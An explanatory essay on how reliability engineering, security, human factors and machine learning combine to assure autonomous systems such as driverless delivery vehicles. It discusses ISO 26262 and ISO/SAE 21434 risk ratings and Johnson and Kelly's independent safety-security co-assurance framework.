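# Combining reliability engineering, security, human factors and machine learning in the assurance of autonomous systems

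## Four fields and what each accepts as evidence

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions for long periods without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, inspection drones and some underwater vehicles. Before such a machine operates among people, someone has to decide whether it is fit to. Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. The word also refers to the evidence this work produces.

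Four professions supply most of that evidence. Reliability engineers study how often parts fail and what happens when they do. Security engineers protect a system against people who try to make it misbehave or give up information. Human-factors researchers study how people perceive, decide and act when they work with or near a machine. Machine-learning engineers build and test components that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These groups are trained differently and prove their claims in different ways, and people still disagree about how to combine their findings into one judgement about a machine.

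### A delivery vehicle at a crossing

A hypothetical driverless delivery vehicle the size of a small van has a braking system with two hydraulic circuits, a learned detector that picks out pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and a wireless link to a control room. A remote operator there watches ten such vehicles and can order any of them to stop. The makers have specified the conditions in which the vehicle is to operate, called its operational design domain: town streets, daylight, no snow, and a speed of no more than 36 kilometres an hour. The vehicle is approaching a pedestrian crossing at that maximum speed, 10 metres per second, as a woman steps off the kerb.

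The numbers in this example are invented. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and braking at a steady deceleration *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At 10 metres per second with good brakes (*a* = 5 metres per second squared), that is 10 metres. The vehicle travels another 5 metres during the half second that the detector and planning software take to react, so it needs 15 metres in all. If the detector normally recognises a pedestrian at 25 metres, there are 10 metres to spare.

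A worn part can eliminate that margin. If worn brake pads halve the deceleration, braking takes 20 metres and the reaction still takes 5, so the vehicle stops just as its front bumper reaches the crossing, and with any further wear it would hit her.

An attacker can remove the stopping margin even when the brakes work perfectly. The attacker uses the wireless link to install altered software that raises the confidence the detector must reach before it reports a pedestrian. The detector then reports the pedestrian at 12 metres, but the vehicle needs 15 metres to stop.

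In another case, there is no fault or attacker, but the woman is carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Almost none of the detector's training images showed a person with that outline, and it classifies her as street furniture until she is 8 metres away.

In the last case the detector gives an uncertain result and the software refers it to the operator. His screen shows "vehicle holding". The software engineers meant that the vehicle was holding its speed, but he takes it to mean that the vehicle has stopped and turns to another screen.

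In all four cases, the vehicle is approaching the crossing too fast to stop in time. This is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. If the crossing had been empty, nobody would have been hurt and perhaps nobody would have noticed. Although the hazard is the same, each case needs a different profession to make the repair, and the evidence that could have given warning also comes from that profession.

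### Safe, reliable, secure

This section distinguishes safety, reliability and security, which have similar meanings in ordinary speech. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Reliability is the probability that a system does what is specified for a stated time under stated conditions. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to make the system misbehave or reveal information.

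A reliable system can be unsafe. A specification might require a vehicle to keep its speed wherever a sign gives it priority. A vehicle that does this on every trip for ten years has a perfect reliability record, but it will still hit anyone who steps out in front of it. A system can also be safe when it fails, as when a vehicle with a flat battery in the depot cannot do its job but endangers no one.

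The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). They treat reliability (continuity of correct service) and safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment) as attributes of dependability, along with availability, integrity and maintainability. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and fail-halt if they are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. A fail-halt delivery vehicle may not be fail-safe, because a halt at the kerb is minor but a halt across tram tracks may not be. Avižienis and colleagues also note that some attributes conflict, including availability and safety, so designers have to trade one against the other. For example, a vehicle that stops at every doubtful shadow will deliver few parcels.

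Security, in the same taxonomy, is a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. A thief who copies the customers' addresses from the vehicle breaches its security without making it more likely to hit anyone. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops of researchers and officials in the United States, defines a secure system as one that behaves as designed and implemented even when under attack. The vehicle that mistakes a woman with cardboard for street furniture meets that definition, although it is unsafe.

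Avižienis and colleagues designed their scheme to describe both breakdowns and attacks with one chain of cause and effect. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service the user receives departs from correct service. For example, brake wear is a fault, low braking force is the resulting error, and a late stop is the failure. An attack is a malicious fault from outside the system, and it usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. They compare an intrusion attempt to a burst of interference that "exploits" a lack of shielding. Their eight ways of classifying faults give 256 conceivable combinations, of which they judged 31 likely.

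Three of the four mishaps at the crossing fit easily into this scheme. The worn brake is a natural, internal, physical fault. The altered software is a malicious, human-made fault. The operator's misreading is a human-made fault without malice. Within that category, the taxonomy distinguishes mistakes, which the person is unaware of making, from bad decisions, which are deliberate but wrong.

The cardboard case is harder to classify because no part broke and nobody erred at the time. The nearest category is the specification fault, where the system does what its specification says and the result is still unacceptable. In their 2016 slides, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner argue that a learned component has no written list of requirements, so its training data become its requirements in practice. On that reading, a missing picture is a missing requirement.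 They also ask how anyone would know that the data were complete. A gap is much harder for an engineer to notice among a million photographs than in a written requirement.

The taxonomy lets a reliability engineer and a security engineer describe the same accident in the same words, but it offers no common measure and does not show how much weight each should give the other's test results. Avižienis and colleagues wrote that no consensus had emerged on how to measure dependability and security, and they listed unified measures among future tasks.

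Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), argues that this is damaging in engineering documents and proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*), which suggests guarding and protection, for security. Official names of laws and standards would not change. At present, "safety-security co-assurance", which means assessing safety and security so that each assessment accounts for the other's assumptions and changes, translates roughly as "*anquan*-*anquan* joint assurance". English has separate words, and institutions use them to mark real differences. Zhao's opening example is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and criminal misuse.

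Zhao's main example would also fit the crossing. The developers of an automated vehicle claim to have a countermeasure for every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes a threshold in the perception software. This security threat invalidates a safety claim. Zhao argues that if the review papers call the whole matter an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and never ask for a threat model or evidence about the signature check.

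Zhao supports this with examples and with theory about how classifications shape work, but doesn't count the reviews that went wrong, so the size of the effect is unknown. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the boundary between safety and security. Its abstract describes safety as freedom from intolerable *non-adversarial* harm, which would exclude a pedestrian struck by a hijacked vehicle. The update example treats her injury as a safety matter with a security cause, which is the better usage because she is just as hurt whether or not somebody intended it. Zhao also borrows a rule of thumb from the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. A hijacking involves both, since the attacker first compromises the vehicle over the wireless link and the vehicle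 then hits someone.

### What each field accepts as proof

Reliability engineers work with failure rates, which they estimate from tests or service records. If a part fails at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the probability that it survives *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). To get from parts to a whole function, they draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down through "and" and "or" branches to the component failures that could cause it. For example, the unwanted event might be the loss of both brake circuits. If each circuit fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so both fail on one trip in 100 million.

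That figure depends heavily on the two circuits failing independently. Suppose that one circuit failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other circuit, such as contaminated fluid. Both circuits would then fail on roughly one trip in a million, a hundred times as often. Avižienis and colleagues point out that duplicating a channel in identical form relies on hardware parts failing independently. The method has a very good record where its assumptions hold well enough. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million sectors (single flights). At that rate, a person could take one flight every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash.

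Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and skill, and why. For the delivery vehicle, it might include a thief with a laptop at the roadside and a dismissed employee who still has a password, but leave out a foreign intelligence service. Testers then play the attackers and try to get in. If they fail, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and the time they had. Topcu and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while the defender has to cover many, including those in old layers of operating systems and software libraries beneath the newer functions. A learned detector adds more vulnerabilities, because an attacker can corrupt its training images or craft an image that fools it.

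Human-factors researchers run experiments with participants. To test the "vehicle holding" message, they might seat forty operators at a simulated control desk, show half of them that wording and the other half "vehicle still moving", and count how many in each group order a stop within two seconds. The result carries over to the control room if the participants, tasks and workload resemble those of the real job, which is difficult to arrange. Topcu and colleagues say that deployment with proper assurance lags behind the technology partly because testbeds lack the complexity of the intended surroundings. They also say that people may refuse to use a machine, distrust it or trust it too much if it behaves unexpectedly or they cannot see why it acts as it does.

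Machine-learning engineers train the detector on some of their labelled images and score it on the rest, which it has not seen. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the British government's defence laboratory, compares this test to an examination. Testing on the training images would be like giving a student the answers along with the paper, while testing on unrelated images would be like examining a student of French in the history of art.

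The score estimates how often the detector is right on scenes like those in the test set. It is a poor guide to performance on other scenes, and it can become irrelevant under distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show where the errors lie. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may miss them at random, or it may miss nearly everyone who carries something large.

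| Field | Its question | Usual evidence | Assumption behind the evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineering | How often will a part or function fail, and what fails with it? | Failure rates; fault trees | Parts keep failing at the measured rate, and independently unless the tree shows a shared cause | Clearly more failures than the rate allows; one cause that disables parts counted as separate |
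| Security | Can someone make the vehicle misbehave or give up information? | Threat models; attack tests | The threat model covers the real attackers, and the testers matched them in skill and time | One working attack that the claim ruled out; a real attacker whom the model left out |
| Human factors | Will people notice, understand and act in time? | Experiments with participants | Participants, tasks and workload resemble the real job | Operators on a real shift miss or misread events that participants handled |
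| Machine learning | How often is the learned component right on examples it has not seen? | Scores on held-out data | Scenes in use resemble those in the test set, and the labels are correct | Distribution shift; a kind of scene on which errors cluster |

The last column does not show that a single counterexample disproves some claims but not others. If a brake circuit is claimed to fail on one trip in 10,000, a failure tomorrow would not disprove the claim. A failure within the circuit's first hundred trips would be a one-in-a-hundred event under the claimed rate, so an engineer would grow suspicious but could not call the claim false. However, a single success would disprove the claim that nobody can reach the brakes over the wireless link. People used to one kind of claim tend to misjudge the other, and a security engineer may not understand why a reliability engineer is calm about a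 known failure.

All four fields, though, could agree on looking for evidence against a system as well as for it. Dstl advises assessors to do this by trying to make the system misbehave, and adds that an assessor who finds no such evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

### Remedies that undo each other

The makers of an autonomous system cannot simply commission four reports, one for each kind of evidence, and combine them, because each report assumes something that another profession is free to change.

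After the break-in, the security engineers issue a patch that encrypts the traffic between the cameras and the computer. The patch works, but it runs on the same processor as the detector and lengthens the vehicle's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the delay uses up 3 of the 10 spare metres. The vehicle can still stop, but every stopping distance in the safety file was obtained with the software from before the patch. Topcu and colleagues point out that an autonomous system has to sense, interpret and act within strict time limits, and that defence against attack competes with these tasks for scarce computing power. Dstl's rule is that tests give confidence in one particular combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that a change to any of them means testing again. If applied strictly, the rule requires a new round of tests after each patch. Leaving the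 vulnerability unpatched is no better, and a separate literature studies the conflict between patching and stability.

The human-factors remedy for the operator's mistake might be an alarm that sounds whenever the detector is unsure at a crossing. Suppose each of his ten vehicles passes 200 crossings a day and the alarm sounds needlessly at 1 per cent of them. He then hears 20 false alarms a day, or about 600 for every real one if a real emergency arises once a month. An experiment in which half the alarms were real could accurately show participants responding in under two seconds, but that figure would be a poor guide to response times in the control room. The alarm's designers assumed that the operator would be free and attentive, but whether he is depends on the detector's error rate, which is another department's responsibility.

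The machine-learning engineers collect pictures of people carrying large objects and retrain the detector. It now recognises the woman with the cardboard, but the vehicle also brakes for wheelie bins. Over several months the operators had learned that a sudden stop meant a person in the road. That is no longer reliably true, and nobody has told them. Topcu and colleagues raise the open question of when a system update should require recertifying the machine, its human operators or the two in combination, and when operators need retraining.

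Reliability engineers can cause the same sort of trouble when they answer a worry about the brake controller by fitting a second, identical one. This is sound practice against random breakdown, but it does not protect against a design fault because both copies contain it, as Avižienis and colleagues observe of repeatable faults of this kind. Protecting against that would require a separately designed second controller. An attacker who has a way into one controller also has a way into the other, so multiplying their failure probabilities in the fault tree, which assumes they fail independently, is no longer valid. Features added for safety can even create the way in. Zhao lists remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels as examples. The delivery vehicle's remote stop command is another, since anyone who steals it can halt every vehicle in town.

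Everyone in these examples did competent work by the standards of their own field. More care within each field would not have prevented the damage, because the assumption that failed was another field's responsibility.

### The case for an interdisciplinary approach

Researchers in autonomous driving reached this conclusion some time ago. In *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that an autonomous vehicle might have to meet a target of perhaps one critical failure per billion operating hours. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery.) They argued that such a strict target would require testers to consider the vehicle with faults present and in exceptional surroundings, as well as in normal operation.

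In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Wagner (2017) argued that safety requires work at every level, from fault-tolerant hardware, through machine learning that copes with unexpected situations and cooperation with human drivers, to suitable regulation. They named two large technical problems, which were checking what a system has learned when it meets inputs unlike any before, and reaching the very high dependability that a full fleet would need. But they suggested that the biggest challenge might be the organisational one of creating a single design and deployment process that covers the safety concerns of all the specialists.

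A correction they later attached to the paper shows how easily a figure can be misquoted when one field borrows it from another. They had cited a figure from American aviation practice as a billion operating hours per catastrophic event. It should have read a billion hours per catastrophic event *due to the failure of a particular function*, where a function is something as broad as the engines' ability to provide enough thrust. A machine with ten such functions, each just meeting the target, would suffer a catastrophe about once in 100 million hours.

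Security is missing from the 2017 abstract's list of levels but appears in Koopman's more recent formulation. In a talk reported by the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, he said that anyone working on machines that use learned components in the physical world needs a basic grasp of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction. His conference talk *Embodied AI Safety* covers these four areas, using robotaxi incidents and drones as cases.

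Topcu and colleagues reached a similar view through workshops in 2019 and 2020 that drew on a wider range of disciplines, including law and ethics. One of their main findings is that the challenges depend on each other. Technical measures for safety, security and privacy involve trade-offs, and postponing one may undermine progress on the others. For instance, vehicles that share data with each other and with road infrastructure may be safer, but they may also reveal where their passengers have been. Topcu and colleagues also hold that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes its assumptions about faults and threats. They ask engineers to replace "design, verify, and deploy" with a cycle in which they verify provisionally and keep checking their assumptions while the system is in use.

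This evidence is the considered opinion of a large group of specialists. Neither Topcu and colleagues nor the abstract of Koopman and Wagner's paper reports a comparison between a project that integrated the fields and one that did not. The workshop report does state the difficulty precisely. It says that engineers may be able to prove mathematically that a vehicle's control software is correct, but can offer only statistics for a neural network that interprets camera images. The report calls for methods to combine these different kinds of guarantees into one for the whole system, but does not provide them.

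Later meetings suggest that the gap has not closed. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues describe a divergence between the safety and machine-learning communities in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the record of an April 2024 seminar that Koopman helped to organise. They argue that better learning algorithms alone will not resolve it. Because safety is a property of a whole system, they consider a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms. Engineers can measure the component's performance, but still need a method for relating that performance to the safety of the vehicle.

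Regulators already expect evidence from all four fields. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Manchester workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, civil aviation and workplace safety. The evidence that participants expected for an autonomous inspection robot included systematic hazard analysis, proof that equipment stays reliable in harsh surroundings, cybersecurity measures from the design stage, simulated and physical tests, and guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed. A developer could not tell from this list what to do if a new patch made half of the items out of date, or how far a strong result on one item could make up for a weak result on another.

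Engineers hold four competing views on how to combine the fields' work. Some would have safety and security specialists keep separate assessments and exchange information at agreed points. Others would start from a single hazard analysis that covers both accidents and attacks. A third group would put all the evidence into one structured argument, known as a safety case. A fourth would give most weight to the operating record, arguing that miles driven and harm done already reflect the effects of worn brakes, intruders, misclassified objects and misread screens.

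## Separate assessments joined at agreed points

The view that changes current practice least of the four lets each profession assess its own property by its own standard. Reliability engineers continue to rate brake failures, and security engineers continue to rate attackers. At points fixed in advance, they tell each other what they have found and changed, then return to their own work. Johnson and Kelly (2019) named this arrangement independent co-assurance in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*. They place it between two arrangements they reject, one in which the teams have little contact and one in which they merge into a single process.

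### How the professions grew apart

Reliability engineering developed in the United States in the 1950s, when the armed forces found that much of their electronic equipment was out of order at any given time. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Human factors developed partly from wartime aviation. In 1947, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied American pilots' errors and traced many of them to the design of cockpit controls. Computer security began with the problem of keeping military secrets on a machine that many people shared. A committee under Willis Ware described this problem for the US Department of Defense in 1970. Machine learning developed mainly in universities, where researchers compared methods by their scores on shared test sets.

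Each group has its own conferences. Security researchers have had the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy since 1980, and machine-learning researchers have had the conference now called NeurIPS since 1987. Regulators often separate the subjects even when one body covers both. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, publishes separate assessment principles for safety and security. Johnson and Kelly write that safety and security staff within a company often sit in different places, and that a company may have a large, established safety team but only a handful of security engineers. Safety engineers value openness and assume that the operator means well, while security engineers consider hiding information a legitimate protection.

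The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems made an early attempt to bring the fields together. EWICS TC7, its technical committee for reliability, safety and security, founded the SAFECOMP conference in 1979. The conference had evidently not led to a common method by 2019, when the York researchers presented their framework there. In *Devil's in the Detail*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) observed that few standards dealt with managing both safety and security risks, and that fewer still gave any detail on how the two interact.

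### The case for keeping them apart

A joint assessment depends on the competence of the people doing it, and few people can judge both a brake circuit and an attack on a software update. Johnson and Kelly complain that integrated methods usually take this competence for granted, although industry surveys in 2016 and 2017 put a lack of skills among the main obstacles to security. A small security team also cannot attend every meeting that a large safety team holds. Specialists who work in the other field may know too little to notice their own mistakes. For example, a brake engineer may approve the signature check on software updates when a security engineer would not, and be more confident in that judgment than the security engineer.

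Separate assessments also make it clear who is responsible for each claim. A security engineer who signs the claim that nobody can install unsigned software on the delivery vehicle has to answer for it if someone does. Responsibility is less clear where fields meet. A British working group on security and safety, whose open questions Johnson later collected, could not say who is responsible for checking that someone has dealt with the security aspects of safety.

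Safety and security work also proceed at different paces. Johnson and Kelly point out that several major security patches may appear in less time than a full joint analysis takes. A team that reopened the whole analysis for each patch might therefore never finish one. Disclosure is another source of conflict. A safety regulator wants a transparent argument that the machine is safe, but the same document could show an attacker the machine's weak points. With separate files, the company can share the safety argument widely and restrict the details of its defences.

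The professions' own methods have been in use for decades, but no unified method had been widely adopted by 2019. Johnson and Kelly take this as a sign that unified methods are unrealistic for complex projects. They may be right, but companies also keep old methods out of habit or because their regulator expects them, so low adoption is weak evidence about which method works better. The argument from competence does not depend on adoption rates. Zhao also supports separate assessments on the conceptual ground that engineers have to distinguish safety from security before they can study how one affects the other.

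### A standard for each gap

The documents that carmakers work under illustrate this division of labour. Most come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees added them one at a time as engineers found kinds of harm that the existing ones did not cover.

| Document | Current edition | What it covers | Nearest case at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 (second edition) | Harm caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | The brake controller fails |
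| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Harm without a fault, from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse | The detector takes a woman carrying cardboard for street furniture |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Engineering against attacks, from first concept to scrapping | An intruder alters the detector's software |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since 2021, with later amendments | Official approval of how a manufacturer manages cybersecurity | The same intrusion, as a matter of law |
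| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Components that use artificial intelligence, including their data | The training images lack people with large objects |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and testing of an automated driving system as a whole | The vehicle's response to all of these |

ISO 26262 came first, in 2011, and applies when something malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", as when a camera system misjudges a scene even though every part works as its designers intended. Neither covers deliberate attacks, which ISO/SAE 21434, written jointly with the American engineering society SAE, addresses. Following that standard is voluntary, but in countries that apply UN Regulation 155, an authority must certify a manufacturer's cybersecurity management system before the manufacturer can get approval for a new type of vehicle.

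The two newest documents have a lower status than full standards. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification, combines the subjects for automated driving.

Even this large family of standards has gaps. ISO 26262 does not cover worn brake pads because they are mechanical, so the older braking regulations and roadworthiness inspections have to cover them. No standard specifically covers the mistake of the operator who misread "vehicle holding". It falls partly under foreseeable misuse in ISO 21448 and partly under the control room's training and staffing, which vehicle engineers do not usually control.

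### Two grades for one loss of braking

Suppose the safety and security teams each rate the same event, in which the delivery vehicle loses its brakes as it approaches the crossing at 36 kilometres an hour. The ratings below are invented, but they follow the standards' methods.

Under ISO 26262, the safety engineers assume that the braking electronics have failed, then rate severity, exposure and controllability. They rate *severity* (S0 to S3) as S3 because a van at that speed can kill a pedestrian. *Exposure* (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter. They choose E4 because the van spends well over a tenth of its working time near pedestrians. *Controllability* (C0 to C3) is the chance that someone could still avert the harm. They choose C3 because the van has no driver and the remote operator's stop command won't work if the brakes do not respond.

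ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function and how often it may fail. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a table for the conversion, but adding the ratings gives the same result when all three are above zero. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Here 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the braking function is ASIL D. Among other requirements, its designers must aim for fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

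The security engineers start with an attacker sending a false command over the wireless link to disable the brakes. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they rate the *impact* on safety, money, operation and privacy. For safety, they use the severity classes of ISO 26262, with S3 corresponding to "severe", the highest impact rating. They then rate *attack feasibility*. One method in the standard's annexes assigns points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment, with more points for a harder attack. They judge that this attack would take an expert up to six months (17 points for time and 6 for expertise) and require some restricted documents (3 points), but no special access or equipment. The total is 26, which counts as "very low" feasibility because it is at least 25. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact with very low feasibility gives a risk value of 2 on a scale from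 1 to 5.

A month later somebody publishes the method online. Someone with only proficient skills could now use it within a week, working from public information, which scores 4 points in total. Feasibility becomes "high" and the risk value rises to 5. The vehicle has not changed, and the loss of braking is still ASIL D.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The braking electronics have failed | Someone wants to disable the brakes |
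| Ratings | Severity S3, exposure E4, controllability C3 | Impact severe, feasibility very low |
| Grade | ASIL D | Risk value 2 |
| Grade after the method appears online | ASIL D | Risk value 5 |
| What the grade decides | How rigorously to develop the function, and how rarely it may fail | Whether to treat the risk, and how urgently |

Grade D can therefore go with a risk value of either 2 or 5. Converting risk values to grades fails too. A holding function might matter only on a steep ferry ramp that the vehicle visits less than once a year. A failure there could kill someone and nobody could stop it, but the exposure is only E1, so the total is 7 and the grade is ASIL A. An attacker, however, can wait until the vehicle is on the ramp. If the attack is easy, its risk value is 5, the same as for the brakes. No table could convert between the two ratings, because only the safety grade takes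 account of exposure and controllability, and only the security risk value takes account of attack feasibility.

ISO/SAE 21434 also outlines "cybersecurity assurance levels", which are closer to ASILs because they concern the rigour of development. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), reports the British working group's view that safety and security levels might in principle be mapped onto each other, but that the standards give no method for doing so. In slides for CIF Seminars (2021), Johnson likened combining the two kinds of risk to comparing apples and oranges. She and Kelly had argued earlier that a single measure discards too much information about uncertainty. In the braking example, a merged score of "high" would hide that one part of it could be out of date by next week. The teams would do better to exchange the inputs to their scores. Severity means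 the same to both, and the security team can use the safety team's list of failures that could kill someone without knowing what ASIL D requires.

### Independent co-assurance step by step

In her thesis, Johnson turns this exchange into a five-step procedure. She applies it to the example of an insulin pump, a portable device that automatically gives insulin to a diabetic patient.

1. The safety and security teams meet to agree on shared goals, a dictionary and the points at which they will exchange information, which Johnson calls synchronisation points. The dictionary may keep two definitions of one word. For the pump, "likelihood" in safety might come from the service records of similar devices, whereas in security it is a subjective estimate of whether someone will attack and succeed.
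2. Each team plans its own work separately. It lists the tasks, the information that each one needs and any gaps it cannot yet fill.
3. Each team builds its own argument and connects its documents to the claims they support. A fault tree, for example, might support the claim that the designers have dealt adequately with the risk of an excessive dose.
4. At the agreed points, the teams link items across the border. The pump's fault tree contains the event "malicious issuing of commands", and the security team's attack tree, a similar diagram of the routes open to an attacker, ends in the same event. An expert joins the two.
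5. When something changes, the teams follow the links to see which claims it affects.

In October 2016 researchers disclosed weaknesses in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. Its remote control sent unencrypted commands and paired weakly with the pump, so an attacker could imitate the remote and trigger a dose. With Johnson's links in place, a security engineer who added these weaknesses to the attack tree could trace them through the fault tree to the claim about excessive doses. The company's experts would still have to decide what to do, but they could spend their time on that decision instead of on finding out which claims were in doubt.

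The same procedure would have helped with the encryption patch that slowed the delivery vehicle's reactions. If the safety engineers had said at the first meeting that every stopping distance depends on reaction time, they would have repeated the track tests after the patch. But they could only have recorded that link if someone had thought of it. Johnson acknowledges this limit, writing that her method deals mainly with "known unknowns", the kinds of interaction that people can foresee from existing data or categories.

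Synchronisation points can come at any stage, including after the product is in use, when Johnson expects most of the changes from security to arise. She does not fix their number, which depends on regulation, the time and money available, and what each analysis needs from the other. An American guidance document on medical device security provides three points of contact with the safety process, which she regards as the minimum for certification.

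To settle conflicts, the teams classify each interaction as a conflict, a potential conflict or no conflict. They record how the two items affect each other, attach this to a claim, and look for a way to remove or reduce the risk. Johnson suggests taking the most severe items first, keeping shared decisions to a minimum and writing down the reasons for each compromise. The experts then have to negotiate. She gives no rule about which side should prevail if the security team wants to patch tonight and the safety team wants three weeks of tests, so a company that adopted the method would still have to name the person who decides.

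The evidence that the approach works is limited. Johnson calls her evaluation partial and concludes that the approach has "some utility". In a case study of hospital infusion pumps, she linked published lists of hazards and threats and found three interactions that the original guidance did not mention. In one, designers had rated a low battery as only a moderate hazard, so they might not have built the battery system to the highest integrity level. An attacker who could reach many connected pumps might exploit that weakness to disrupt a hospital. This discovery is useful, but Johnson made it in a desk study of her own method, and no second team tried to find the same interactions without the method.

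Some months before the thesis, *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework(SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) applied the framework to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. A working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club later based its guidance, *Security Informed Safety* (SISWG, 2025), on the same framework. It used the framework to build a combined safety and security argument because the group judged that earlier guidance offered principles but little help with structure.

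Johnson also lists the method's drawbacks. Synchronisation adds work and creates more documents to maintain. It still needs some people who understand both fields, if only to agree on the dictionary, and it may produce a false sense of security if used carelessly. Her framework also joins only safety and security. Four professions form six pairs, and the delivery vehicle's makers would need to agree on what each pair should exchange. The alarm that sounded 20 times a day resulted from a problem between machine learning and human factors, a pair the framework does not cover.

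### What happens between the meetings

Critics of this approach doubt that companies will exchange the right information if most of their work stays separate. Troubitsyna and colleagues record that participants in the 2024 seminar found safety and security "often siloed" in companies and agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 do not provide clear methods for bringing security risks into a safety assessment. Companies have therefore devised their own protocols, which are inconsistent and may leave vulnerabilities. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires functional safety and cybersecurity staff to communicate, but a company can meet that requirement with a monthly meeting, even if the staff never discuss reaction times.

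Participants also raised the more basic difficulty that security, unlike safety, is not compositional. Engineers can often build a safety argument from parts by showing that each component does its job and that the connections between them are sound. But two components that are each secure alone may be insecure together, for instance if one trusts every message from the other. If the participants are right, separate files will not be enough for security, however the work is divided, because some weaknesses exist only in the whole system.

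The seminar called for integrated safety and security architectures and for closer collaboration between teams. Its findings summarise discussions among 38 people and include no counts of companies or projects. The organisers describe the group as experts in avionics, cars, machine learning, simulation, testing and safety engineering, and do not mention security. The consensus may therefore reflect a safety perspective.

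Johnson and Kelly would accept much of the diagnosis. They write that the two teams' models diverge over time, and that information about trade-offs often arrives long after the decisions it should have influenced. Johnson's thesis also draws on research into "probative blindness", a term for activities that give people more confidence than the knowledge gained justifies. A synchronisation meeting could become such an activity. The minutes would show that both teams attended and approved each other's documents, and an auditor might take that as evidence that each team had understood the other's work.

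Interview studies show in more detail how specialists work together, though mostly from the machine-learning side. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about work between data scientists and software engineers. The two groups had difficulty with requirements, data and integrating the learned model into the product, mostly because of problems with communication, documentation, engineering and process. Synchronisation points would be needed in these same areas. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed both developers of learned systems and security staff at 28 organisations. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect such systems against attack, so their developers and security staff would have had little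 to exchange at a meeting.

Safety methods may be easier to share. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry machine-learning practitioners about how they managed social and ethical risks, and showed them two techniques from safety engineering. The responses suggested that the techniques could give the practitioners' work a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. All three studies rely on what people said about their work, and few of the participants built machines that could physically injure people. The studies make it plausible that divisions between professions cause problems, but they do not show whether fixed meetings or a merged team would cause fewer.

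### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain is now applying a similar division in its rules for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put a draft out for consultation on 17 June 2026. Ministers will use the statement to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and later to judge the whole fleet's performance each year.

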